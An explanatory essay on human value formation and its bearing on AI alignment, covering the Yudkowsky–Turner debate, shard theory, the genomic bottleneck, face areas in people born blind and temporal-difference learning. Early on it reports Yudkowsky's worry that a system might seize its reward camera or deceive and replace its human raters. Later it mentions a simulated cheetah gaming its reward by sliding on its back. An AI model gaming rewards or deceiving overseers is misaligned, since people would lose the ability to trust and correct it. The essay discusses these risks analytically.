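# Whether genes and environment make human values predictable, and what that means for aligning AI

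## The dispute and three meanings of "predictable"

Human value formation is the process by which people come to care about particular things, such as a dish, a brother or the family dog. Genes and surroundings both contribute, and psychologists and geneticists have long studied the role of each. Since 2022 the process has also interested researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend for them. They are interested because a newborn has no concept of a dog and no gene contains one, yet a few years later many children would cry for days if they lost the family dog. If genes and surroundings produce that attachment in an orderly way, people who build artificial learning systems might be able to arrange the inputs to get the values they want. People disagree about how far the human case supports this hope, and much of the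 disagreement depends on what "predictable" means.

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour by hand. They first choose an architecture, which amounts to a very large set of adjustable numbers and the rules for combining them. During training, the system produces outputs, a formula scores them, and an automatic procedure, usually gradient descent, makes small changes to the numbers to improve the score. The score is called a loss if it measures error and a reward if it measures success. As it trains, a system may also acquire a world model, a learned internal picture of what exists and how it behaves.

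Brains have counterparts to both. Genes direct the growth of circuits that turn certain signals, such as sweetness or pain, into reinforcement, which makes the behaviour that came just before more or less likely in future. Each brain also builds its own world model from experience. A learned value is a lasting tendency to choose in favour of something, acquired during life and attached to a learned concept such as "dog". A woman's attachment to her grandmother's plum cake is a learned value, but a baby's liking for sugar is not, because babies don't have to learn it.

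### The exchange over *AGI Ruin*

The argument about dogs began on the discussion site LessWrong in June 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, listed reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level ability in every area, would kill everyone if its builders carried on as they were. In item 19 of the edited text, MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded), he claims that nobody knows how to use losses, sensory inputs or rewards to direct a system's goals at particular things in the environment. He thinks that, on paper, these tools can aim a system only at "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward".

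Suppose the builders reward a system whenever a camera shows a room full of contented people. The system gets the reward for the picture, whether or not the people are actually contented. Yudkowsky objects that no one can name a function of the camera's input that gives a high reward only in safe worlds. A sufficiently capable system could get the right picture by taking control of the camera. He thinks human approval is no better as a signal, because a system can also earn approval by deceiving the people who give it, or by replacing them.

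Yudkowsky accepts that minds can care about the world. He allows that a system's goal could point at something in the environment "by accident", and he grants that humans ended up with goals that point at least partially at their environments. His claim is about known methods, and he states that nothing on his list is impossible in principle.

Two of his other items bear on the case, and one is about evolution. Natural selection worked on a single simple criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. Humans do not pursue fitness as a goal, and they invented contraception once they had the technology. MIRI's text treats this as the only known case of an optimising process that produced a general intelligence, and the intelligence did not want what the process had selected for. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AGI Ruin*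 answered that humans inherited from much simpler ancestors crude heuristics that point towards fitness, and that these still more or less work.

The other item contrasts beliefs with goals. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which correct it. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits all the training cases but departs from the intended goal everywhere else. Minds that grow up in the same world should therefore converge on much the same concept of a dog, because failed predictions about dogs would correct their errors. This reasoning gives no grounds to expect them to converge on caring about dogs, so if people do, that needs another explanation.

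Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout and who later published a reply to the list quote by quote, seized on the word "accident" in the comments. Did evolution stumble on a way to orient people towards the real world, he asked, or does every child separately have the same accident? He then set out an argument that he offered as a description of actual events and expressly not as an analogy. In paraphrase:

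1. Evolution arrived at the human genome.
2. The genome specifies a human brain.
3. That brain learns most of its knowledge and most of its values over a lifetime.
4. Human brains reliably come to care about certain classes of real objects, dogs among them.
5. Somewhere on the path from genome through learning to values, therefore, there is a process that reliably produces values about real objects.

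The argument depends mainly on the fourth step. Nobody in this debate contests the first two, and the third, though "most" is open to argument, needs to be true only of dogs. The fifth nearly restates the fourth, because if something happens reliably, some process makes it happen reliably. So the argument succeeds against anyone who thinks it is a fluke that humans care about the world. It does not contradict Yudkowsky's statement that no method is known, because a process can happen in every child without anyone knowing how it works.

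Turner guessed that the genome needs no more than crude built-in reward circuitry, reinforcement learning, and a brain that learns by predicting its own inputs to produce human values. He and Quintin Pope developed this into shard theory, which holds that values are context-triggered decision tendencies that reinforcement builds up from simple innate rewards. Part of the motivation was a problem Turner calls information inaccessibility. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* gives the example of people who want to build an AI that values trees. Before training, they cannot say where in the system the concept "tree" will be. The genome likewise cannot specify in advance where a child's concepts will form in the brain, so Turner finds it puzzling that people almost always care about other people.

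### What the critics granted

In the comments, one reader objected that Turner had the levels wrong. Developers run a search procedure that picks an AI system's final settings, rather than picking them directly. This puts developers in evolution's position, which the reader saw as a warning. Turner answered that the genome does not pick a brain's final settings either. Like developers, it lays down a learning architecture and leaves the rest to learning. He asked the critic to set aside the idea of rerunning evolution. The critic was not persuaded, and replied that people also choose how the search runs. The two mapped biology onto engineering differently, and neither gave a test that would settle which mapping is right.

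A second reader thought biology was a useful source of ideas but doubted that people are a model of safety. The reader argued that people live among rough equals, and that those who gain great power often stop acting on the concerns that ordinary people profess. The reader still conceded that there is an astounding regularity in what people end up caring about. Turner replied that this regularity was exactly his claim, and that he was not claiming that 95% of people form values one would want to see in an AGI. This large concession limits the argument to whether people reliably come to care about real objects, and leaves aside whether those people are good or would stay good if they gained great power.

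The most instructive exchange was with a critic who thought Turner had changed the subject. The critic took Yudkowsky's worry to be whether anyone can point an AI at a very specific task in the world, not whether an AI would care only about experiences in its own head. The critic distinguished valuing something physical from valuing a very specific physical thing, and both from wanting that thing merely as a means. The critic accepted Turner's summary of the objection, which was that minds can care about reality but nobody knows how to target value formation at a chosen part of it.

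Turner responded by ranking three goals by difficulty. The easiest is to build a mind that values its own sensory signals. The second is to build one that dependably values something beyond those signals, with no guarantee of what that something will be. The hardest is to build one that dependably values a particular kind of thing, such as diamonds. He thought that alignment research had no account of how to achieve even the second, and he claimed that the genome achieves the third, since a child who grows up with a dog will very probably come to value that dog for its own sake.

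The critic agreed but thought this moved the argument only a little, because everyone had already accepted that it was possible. The human case might still be evidence that it is easier than people had supposed, which the critic considered at least a small update. To find stronger evidence, the critic suggested looking for things that people consistently value even though no simple sensation accompanies them. The wish not to live inside a simulated world is a better example than sex, because many people have it and no sensory reward obviously shapes it, whereas orgasm directly reinforces sex. This advice is useful for weighing the examples of food, people and dogs, because innate sensations accompany them to very different degrees.

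The exchange also distinguished caring about dogs from wanting as many dogs as possible, which hardly any dog lover wants. The evidence from humans is about caring, not maximising. Turner weakly suspected that getting an agent to maximise would be harder than getting it to care about real dogs in the first place.

The dispute has stayed open. Posts that link to Yudkowsky's original include *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, from April 2026, and an August 2026 interview in which Turner discusses his disagreements with Yudkowsky.

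### Values as a function of genome and environment

A little notation keeps the claims apart. Let

V = f(G, E)

where G is a person's genome, E is the environment and V is the collection of learned values that the person has as an adult. The function f stands for everything that happens in between: the growth of the brain, the reinforcement, the learning of concepts, the years of habit.

E has to be broad enough to include the womb, diet, caregivers, language, pets and luck. According to a presidential column of the Association for Psychological Science, each generation faces a slightly different environment and has to invent different goals, values and norms to cope with it, while caregivers pass on the old ones. A genome that yields one set of values in a fishing village in 1700 may yield another in a suburb today. Any claim that humans reliably value something therefore depends on an unstated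 assumption about which environments count as ordinary.

V is a collection of values that need not be consistent. Another participant in the wider discussion of shard theory objected that a person's values often contradict each other, as when an addict takes a drug while wishing not to, and that they only seem coherent because people rationalise them afterwards. The notation still works if this is right, because V can contain both a craving and a wish to be rid of it, and one can still ask how each arose.

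Because E includes luck, V = f(G, E) is true almost by definition. The same genome and the same environment, including every accident, give the same values. The equation means only that genes and environment together determine values, which doesn't show that values are predictable. Next month's weather is also a function of the present state of the atmosphere, but no one can forecast it in detail. The important questions are what shape f has, how much people know about it, and how much of G and E anyone can choose.

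In this notation, Yudkowsky's evolutionary example and Turner's dog example are evidence about different things. Over many generations, selection changed G according to fitness, yet the resulting V contains little explicit concern for fitness. This is evidence about what happens when an outside process selects G by results, using its own criterion. Turner's example is evidence about f with G roughly fixed, because human development in ordinary homes repeatedly produces similar things in V. Both observations can be true, since a process may produce much the same result a billion times even if that result is not what the selection criterion described. Turner denies that evolution is the only known case of a learning process missing its criterion. At the least, every childhood is a separate run of f, so the human record contains billions of runs, while the evolutionary record of general intelligence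 contains one.

For AI, the rough counterpart of G would be the architecture and the reward or loss, and the counterpart of E would be the training data. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope argued for copying the causal process behind human values, saying this gives the best chance of getting right the aspects that nobody has thought to specify.

### Reliable, forecastable, steerable

People call the formation of a value predictable in at least three senses, and the comments on *AGI Ruin* slide between them.

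Value formation is reliable when most people in ordinary environments end up with the same value. In the notation, when G and E are drawn from ordinary human lives, V usually includes that value. Reliability is a fact about frequencies, so a census could establish it without any theory of how values form.

Value formation is forecastable when someone who knows the inputs, but has not seen the outcome, could say what will be valued. This requires knowing f, or at least the relevant part of it. In a weak sense, every reliable value is forecastable, because once a thousand children have grown fond of their dogs, anyone can predict that the next child will too. The stricter sense at issue here rules out forecasting from past cases. It matters most for a new kind of mind, which has no track record.

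Value formation is steerable if someone can change the environment E, or in principle the genes G, and so shift the values V to an intended target without much else going wrong.

If nineteen in twenty children who grow up with a dog come to love it, that value is reliable. But a clever visitor who has never seen a pet or a pet owner might fail to predict it, even with a complete list of a newborn's reflexes and innate rewards and an inventory of the household: two parents, a sofa, a warm stove, a television and a dog. Asked what the child will care about for its own sake at age ten, she might say the stove, because it is warm, always there and close to the food. If she can't do better than that, the child's love for the dog is still reliable, but nobody could have forecast it from those inputs.

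Suppose next that the visitor works out the mechanism, which depends on a gene variant (invented for this example) that makes children respond strongly to animals. She can now read a child's genome and say correctly, in advance, whether the child will love the dog. The parents of a boy without the variant ask how they could get him to love it too. She has nothing to suggest, because more walks and more puppies don't change him. His indifference is forecastable but not steerable with the means his parents have.

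A value can also be steerable without being reliable. A breeder may succeed in raising a daughter who cares passionately about pedigrees by taking her to every show and praising her judgment, even though few people in ordinary homes care about pedigrees. The breeder may have found this method by trial and error with an older child and have no idea why it works.

The conclusion of the five steps is about reliability. They don't show that the visitor would have named the dog. They give some support for steering, though less than Turner's grading of feats suggests. When he says that the genome gets a child to value a specific thing, that thing is whichever animal the family chose to bring home. If they had brought home a cat, the child would probably have loved the cat. This is a real instance of a change in E with a matching change in V, and it counts in Turner's favour. But the range of things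 that could be swapped in is unknown. A child who grew up with a large diamond on the mantelpiece might feel nothing for it, and the argument was originally about targets like the diamond.

### What a frequency leaves out

A small calculation shows how little a high frequency tells us about foresight. The figures are an illustration and come from no survey.

Say that 90% of people come to value some thing. How uncertain should one be about a person picked at random? Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a yes-or-no matter with probability p the formula is

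H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When p = 0.9, the first term is 0.137 and the second is 0.332, so H is about 0.47 bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, so knowing the frequency removes a little over half of it.

Suppose two forecasters estimated the probability that a person holds the value before anyone had counted how many people do. The first understood something about human development and said 90%. The second thought it a bizarre thing to care about and said 1%. A standard scoring rule gives each forecaster a penalty for every person, equal to the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability assigned to what actually happened. The first forecaster's penalty averages 0.47 bits per person, the lowest possible without knowing more about the individuals. The second's averages about 5.98 bits. The population's uncertainty is 0.47 bits in both cases, so the difference of roughly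 5.5 bits measures what the second forecaster failed to understand beforehand. That difference can't be calculated from the 90% figure alone.

The 90% figure also doesn't show how easily the value could be steered. It would be the same if even slight changes in upbringing altered the value but most families raised their children alike, or if the value appeared whatever the family did. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to vary the upbringing or find places where it already varies.

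### The grain of description

Whether a value counts as reliable also depends on how specifically one describes it. Nearly everyone values food, but far fewer people value fermented fish, and those who do mostly grew up where people eat it. Under the broader description, a love of fermented herring still counts as valuing food.

These numbers are again only illustrative. If 99% of people value food, the uncertainty about whether any one person does is 0.08 bits. For the same people, the uncertainty about which of a thousand dishes a person likes best can be almost 10 bits, if every dish is equally likely to be the favourite.

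So a debater can get nearly any answer by choosing how finely to describe values. If the descriptions are broad ("food", "company", "comfort"), human development looks very regular, though an outsider with a list of innate rewards could have guessed most of it. Development looks random if they specify the dish, the friend or the breed. Turner's dog example falls in between, which is partly why it is a good one. "Dog" is too specific to be built into a newborn's reward circuits, but many people share the value.

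Even there, the claim depends on the wording. The narrowest version is that a child who grows up with a particular dog will love that dog. A broader version is that people who have lived with dogs tend to care about dogs in general, which requires the attachment to spread from one animal to a category. The broadest is that humans value dogs, whether or not they have lived with them. A single society that treats dogs as vermin or as meat would count against this last claim but not against the first. Evidence for the first claim does not automatically support the other two.

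How specific a prediction needs to be depends on its use. A parent may be content if the child ends up caring about some kind of animal. Yudkowsky's item 19 is about particular things in the environment. Knowing that a machine will reliably care about something in its environment isn't enough for an engineer who wants it to look after people.

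## Whether genes can pick out a learned concept

In his July 2022 essay on information inaccessibility, Turner concludes that genes cannot build a circuit that detects a learned concept and reacts to it.

Turner's main example is death. Fear at the thought of dying would have helped human ancestors survive, and the simplest way to produce it would be to connect the neurons that represent death to those that produce fear. But a newborn has no neurons that represent death. Some neurons come to represent it years later, probably in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and Turner thinks the cortex probably starts out with random connections. If so, which neurons come to represent death depends on those initial connections and on the child's experience, so genes can't specify in advance which neurons to connect to the ones that produce fear.

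Signals from the senses do have fixed locations. For example, the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in the same place in every embryo. Turner therefore has no objection to the idea that genes could build a circuit that detects a crude pattern in those signals, such as a cute face, and triggers reward.

He says the circuit would have access to the concept of death only if it fired when, and only when, a person was thinking about death. By that standard, he thinks genes cannot build detectors for thoughts about one's family, the suspicion that someone is running a scam, or the difference between reality and fiction. He does not deny that genes influence all of these indirectly, since they help shape the whole adult brain.

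### Turner's three options

An appendix to the essay sets out what Turner calls a trilemma. At least one of these must be true:

1. Information inaccessibility is a problem that AI developers can overcome, and the genome has overcome it.
2. The genome gets round the problem in some way that AI developers cannot copy.
3. The genome cannot directly address the great majority of interesting thoughts and concepts.

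There are only three possibilities: genes pick out most such concepts by a method people can copy, they do so by a method people can't copy, or they don't pick out most of them. Turner argues for the third and thinks that the first or the third would be enormous news for alignment. Only the second is discouraging. If genes have a method that people can copy, engineers might learn it. If genes have none, people come to love dogs and relatives without any circuit that locates "dog" or "relative", and engineers might manage without one too.

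Turner gave probabilities for his view and revised them publicly. He first gave less than 4% to the idea that evolution had produced a circuit that checks whether someone is thinking about other people. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, he put the chance that genes access several interesting mental events at about 8%. At the end of August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of an argument from the 1950s about chicks. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had called a chick's pecking innate. His critic Daniel Lehrman replied that the movements start developing inside the egg, and that calling them "innate" doesn't explain how. Lehrman's argument is a good warning against lazy explanations, but it has little bearing on whether genes can pick out a concept, and it seems a weak reason to cut the estimate by more than half.

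### How much the genome can hold

A separate argument for simple innate machinery starts from the size of the genome. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the human genome at about 3.2 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, and roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. Those genes take up barely 2% of the sequence, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*. The rest includes hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of switches that help turn genes on and off, so the gene count alone understates what the sequence can do.

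The number of letters still sets a ceiling. Each position holds one of four letters, and a choice among four takes two bits, so the whole sequence can carry at most

2 × 3.2 billion = 6.4 billion bits,

or about 800 megabytes. That has to cover the liver and the toenails as well as the brain.

Compare this with a list of the connections in the cortex. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, count about 10¹⁰ neurons there. Each entry in the list has to name the neuron that the connection reaches, and picking one neuron out of 10¹⁰ takes

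log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33 bits.

If the genome held nothing else, it could list about 190 million connections, or one for every fifty neurons. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a full list of the brain's connections would take about 260 terabytes, more than 300,000 times what the genome can carry. That size implies roughly 50 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the ratio higher, at a million or more.

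The genome of a small animal such as the worm *C. elegans* could in principle spell out the animal's whole wiring diagram. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with one yes-or-no entry for every possible pair takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can carry about 200 million.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and one of Shuvaev's co-authors, calls the human mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He proposes that genes specify rules for wiring rather than individual connections. A rule as short as "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Other rules rely on chemical markers on cell surfaces, which guide growing nerve fibres to their targets.

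### Growing a network from a small genome

Simple rules can easily produce grids. Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether a short set of rules could also specify a network that does something useful before it has learned anything, much as a spider is born able to build a web. They used a large artificial network, the "p-network", to perform the task and a much smaller one, the "g-network", to stand in for the genome. Each neuron in the p-network had a label made of binary digits. The g-network took in the labels of two neurons and gave out the strength of the connection between them.

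The researchers trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle. They then tested the rebuilt network with no further training.

On handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and reached about 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A small network with 1,973 numbers, 322 times fewer, generated connections that let the large network classify 94% of new digits correctly before it was trained. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was 79%, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to chance, which shows that accuracy depended on how the strong and weak connections were arranged, not just on the overall mix.

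The method also worked on harder tasks, though compression varied a lot. For colour photographs in ten categories, a network compressed 92-fold started at 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated running cheetah, the researchers reported success at 4.9-fold compression and a modest decline beyond that. The cheetah trained without compression often tumbled along on its head or slid on its back, which earned as much reward as running, whereas the compressed version ran normally.

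Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues used a similar generator to connect the modules of a network that had to remember sequences of binary digits (*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, 2026). When they trained the connections directly, the number of trainable values grew in proportion to the sequence length and to the square of the module size. With the generator, the number hardly changed as the sequences got longer. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes related work in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities of connection between cell types. The resulting networks could control movement without learning.

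So a small genome can supply working skills. But these experiments fall short of the brain's ratio by a factor of a hundred or more, and Shuvaev and colleagues admit that feeding a trained network's connections back into its "genome" is biologically unrealistic. They also tested whether the stored wiring helped with a new task, recognizing house numbers. A network given only the first two layers of the photograph network learned faster than one that started from scratch, while the last two layers slowed learning. The early processing of images carried over, but the later layers, which are closer to the categories, were too specific to the old task.

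The digit network differs from Turner's case in a more basic way, because the researchers decided beforehand which output neuron would stand for "seven" and gave the small network that neuron's label. The experiments show that a compact genome can build a detector for a concept whose location was chosen in advance. Turner doubts that genes can find a concept when experience determines its location later.

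The genome has enough room to record where a learned concept is stored in the brain. An address for one neuron takes 33 bits, so even if the concept of death occupied ten thousand neurons, a complete list of them would fill about 0.005% of the genome. The bottleneck rules out listing every synapse and limits how many detailed concepts genes could describe, but it leaves room for pointers to several hundred concepts. However, genes can encode a concept's location only if that location is predictable before the brain learns the concept. Turner's case therefore depends on whether the locations really are unpredictable.

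### Concepts in the brains of people born blind

Turner considered the possibility that every brain learns to detect edges in one region, then shapes in the next, and finally people in a region that always lies in the same position relative to the others. Genes could then build a circuit that detects the concept of a person there. He rejected this because, he argued, the brains of people born blind assign functions to regions so differently that the concept must end up somewhere else. If caring about others depended on a circuit that relied on the usual location, people born blind wouldn't care about others, but they obviously do.

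One commenter doubted that the anatomy could settle this, since nobody knows how the physical layout of a brain maps onto what it computes. A more direct problem is that brain imaging has found much more regularity for faces than Turner's argument allows.

Sighted people have a patch on the underside of the brain, the fusiform face area, that responds more to faces than to other objects. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* notes that its location varies relatively little between adults. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of people blind from birth as they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. The faces produced a selective response in the same part of the brain, which was visible in individual participants. The study included 15 blind and 15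 sighted people, according to Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*. Nancy Kanwisher, the senior author, told MIT News that the patch had formed "in the same location" without any visual input, though she thought vision probably contributes in sighted people.

An earlier experiment, *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (van den Hurk, Van Baelen and Op de Beeck, 2017), used natural sounds associated with faces, bodies, scenes and objects. It compared 14 people blind from birth with 20 sighted people, who also saw pictures. Responses to sounds were weaker than responses to pictures, but the two groups had strikingly similar maps of which areas preferred which category. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (Arbel, Heimler and Amedi, 2022), adults blind from birth learned to recognise faces using a device that turns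 images into sound, and the fusiform region again showed a preference for faces.

These results remove most of the support that evidence from blind people gave Turner's argument, at least for faces. If the brain area that usually represents faces also does so in someone who has never seen one, a circuit that read from that area would work in blind people too. None of the studies shows that such a circuit exists.

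Other findings fit his view better. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* looked for where the brain tells a Braille letter from its mirror image in people born blind. It found this effect in other regions, but not in the area where sighted readers process printed words. *Reduced lateralization of the language network in the blind* reports that speech activated the usual language regions in both blind and sighted people, but in blind people it also activated the part of the cortex that normally receives signals from the eyes. Reading activated both sides of the brain in blind people and mainly the left side in sighted people. In *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals*, an area that normally handles visual motion became more active when blind listeners heard words, but fell below its resting level when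 sighted listeners did. A fixed connection from that area would therefore carry opposite signals in the two groups.

A recent review by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, covers both bodies of evidence. In one account, each region keeps its normal task, such as analysing shape or motion, but takes its input from other senses. In the other, cortex starts out flexible enough for almost any task, so without signals from the eyes it can come to process language or arithmetic. Researchers also disagree about how much change counts as "reorganisation". Both accounts give long-range connections a large role because these determine what information a region receives. Some evidence suggests that genes partly shape these connections early in life. Ratan Murty and colleagues likewise suggest that long-range connectivity determines where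 the face patch forms.

Face areas still need experience to develop. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques raised from birth without seeing a face. Their keepers wore masks, and dividers hid the other monkeys. After a year the animals had areas for hands, bodies and scenes in the normal positions, but no face areas, and later exposure to faces never fully made up the difference. In humans, Rączy, Linke and colleagues (2025), in *Visual and auditory object representations in ventral visual cortex after restoring sight*, studied people who had surgery to remove congenital cataracts. Their response to scenes was normal, but their selectivity for faces was much weaker than usual. Under ordinary conditions, these responses start to develop early. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* reports a face response near the adult location even in the youngest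 infants tested, and *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* reports information about categories in that region at two months.

These studies suggest a possible solution that Turner's essay did not consider. Genes could influence where in the cortex a concept forms by controlling which signals reach each area. A connection laid down in advance would then reach roughly the right place, so genes may not have to pick out the concept after it has formed.

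Turner later moved in this direction. In October 2024 he raised his estimate from 3% to 30% because of gradient routing, a machine-learning method in which developers choose which parts of a network each kind of data can change. This gives them rough control over where the network stores what it learns. He said it seemed possible, but not clear, that genes do something similar in the cortex. He still considered his original conclusion more likely, but he was much less confident in it.

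The concession applies to some concepts more than others. The shape of a face, which one patch of the brain responds to, is close to sensory input and much simpler than the idea of a person who has plans and can suffer. No comparable evidence shows that "death" or "being cheated" has a standard place in the brain. The Braille result suggests that recent cultural inventions may be especially likely to vary in where the brain represents them, which would be a problem for any theory in which genes pick them out.

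### Finding a concept by example

A commenter on Turner's essay proposed a way for the genome to pick out a learned concept without specifying where in the brain it is. Suppose the genome encoded ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had matured, some innate process could run the pictures through it and find the neuron that responded most strongly to all ten. That neuron would be the one for "tree". The commenter did not believe that genes store literal pictures, but used them to illustrate the idea that a few examples or constraints can single out a concept without defining its boundaries.

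Ten crude sketches of a kilobyte each would take up 80,000 bits, only about 1/80,000 of the genome's capacity.

The commenter thought genes could pick out even the concept of death this way. Death comes after serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves others unable to act. Together, these clues might fit one concept in the brain better than any other, even though no single clue defines death. Some cultures' belief in ghosts would not matter, as long as everyone's concept of death implies that a dead lion can't bite. The commenter also pointed out that very small children, who don't yet have a developed picture of the world, put themselves in danger with no sign of fear.

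Turner accepted that genomes capable of this might exist in theory, but he compared the proposal to an alignment idea that nobody can immediately refute but that fails when tried. He put the combined probability of all such schemes at 4% to 8%, allowing for evolution's many attempts and for clever solutions he had not thought of. He also asked whether the commenter was really agreeing with the third option, since the commenter expected only a few things to be hard-coded and the rest to emerge from their interactions.

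Another reply disputed the commenter's example of a built-in fear of death. Ideas of death vary across cultures, and adults often have to tell children that death is bad and that the dead person has not just gone away. If the aversion were built in, it should appear as soon as a child grasped the concept. A learned aversion is easy to explain without special wiring, because a person who wants anything can work out that dying would prevent it. The commenter conceded that fear of death might come from other fears in this way, but suspected that some of those fears were abstract enough to need the same kind of pointer.

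The proposal has two further weaknesses. First, some brain structure would have to play the examples through a mature cortex and compare the responses of billions of neurons, and nobody in the exchange identified one that does this. Second, the examples would have to be in a form the brain can use. Pictures of people would be useless in someone blind from birth, so the stored examples would also need to involve touch, sound or feelings. In a simpler version, the examples come from experience and a crude innate detector marks them, as when a chick imprints on the first large moving thing it sees.

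The commenter did not think the method would make AI safe, even if it works in people. A much more capable system might use concepts that no human would, and a few examples could then pick out a concept very different from the intended one. The commenter therefore chose the second option, meaning that the human solution exists but does not scale.

### Bodily signals older than the cortex

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks Turner's account starts too late in evolutionary history. Animals were finding food and avoiding danger long before they had a cortex, and many organisms without neurons do so today. By the time the cortex evolved, genes already specified many control circuits that kept hunger, temperature and injury within bounds. Evolution could therefore connect the cortex to circuits that already had goals, instead of leaving it to acquire goals from nothing.

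On Kulveit's account, the connection runs through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The account relies on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs, including signals from the stomach, heart and glands, and learns from the errors. Genes fix the prediction that the body will not be hungry. When hunger arrives, the prediction fails, and the brain can correct the error by eating. To predict and control hunger well, the brain has to learn about bread, kitchens and shops, so the concept of food is tied to the hunger signal as it forms, and no separate mechanism has to find it afterwards. As evidence, Kulveit points out that just thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear, which readers can check on themselves.

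In a later review he called Turner's essay influential but confused on this point. Turner agreed that discussing the older circuitry would have made the essay stronger. He had earlier admitted that evolution might have built a simple food detector in some ancestor with a simpler picture of the world, and that humans could have inherited it. But he asked whether anyone knows that genes gain access to abstract concepts through bodily signals, and what the evidence is.

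The example of the armed stranger does not settle whether genes can pick out a learned concept. Thinking of one does activate the fear circuits, but a person could have learned that link from stories and past frights, which is how Turner would expect it to arise. The fear circuit also fails his strict test, because it responds to loud bangs and steep drops as well as to strangers with weapons. Much of the disagreement is about the word "directly". One critic complained that some people call a method roundabout when others would call it direct specification. Another wanted to replace the word with a measurable question, such as whether it is easier to alter a given value by changing genes or by changing the environment. Heritability studies try to estimate something close to this.

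Kulveit's mechanism is most convincing for concepts tied to an obvious bodily signal. An empty stomach gives the brain something definite to predict, and food fixes it. Kulveit thought genes could pick out love for family relatively easily in the same way. Turner didn't see how the mechanism helped with family, but he also doubted that family was especially hard for genes to pick out, since at least some relatives are usually close enough to see and hear.

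## How innate signals and experience attach value to things

A brain circuit can reward a child who happens to be thinking about a dog, even if the circuit cannot locate the child's concept of a dog. The main accounts of how people acquire values start from this idea and describe much the same sequence of events.

When a neighbour's friendly spaniel leans against a toddler, an innate detector responds to a crude cue, perhaps soft, warm pressure on the skin, and triggers reward. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before, including her rough idea of the dog and her decision to crawl towards it. After enough visits, the idea of the dog influences her choices by itself, so she asks to go next door even when nothing soft or warm is touching her.

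The strengthening depends on credit assignment, which means working out which activity in the brain led to the reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile activating a person's reward centre. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke or meet the friend, and extends them to similar situations.

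Things that regularly come before a reward can become rewarding too. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of a dog trainer who makes a sound before each treat until the dog finds the sound itself rewarding. Psychologists call such a sound a learned reinforcer. The jingle of the spaniel's collar could become a learned reinforcer for the toddler.

### The temporal-difference rule

Temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science, describes this spread with a short formula:

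δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the learner's present situation and s′ is the one that follows. V(s) is the learner's current estimate of how much reward lies ahead from s, and r is the reward that arrives on the way to s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the prediction error: it is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. After each step the learner corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error, called the learning rate:

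V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The following numbers are invented for illustration. In the first stage of each visit, the toddler hears the dog's collar. In the second, the dog is beside her, and contact with it gives a reward of 1 and ends the visit. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, with both estimates starting at zero.

On the first visit, the jingle and having the dog nearby both have a value of 0, so δ is 0 when the jingle plays. Contact is then unexpected, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of having the dog nearby rises to 0.5. On the second visit, the jingle leads to having the dog nearby, which now has value, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The jingle's value rises to 0.225, although no reward has ever arrived when the jingle played.

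| Visit | δ at the jingle | Value of the jingle afterwards | δ at contact | Value of the dog nearby afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

With more visits, the values approach 0.9 for the jingle and 1 for the dog, and the errors shrink towards zero. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the responses of some dopamine-releasing neurons in real brains closely parallel the prediction error in the formula.

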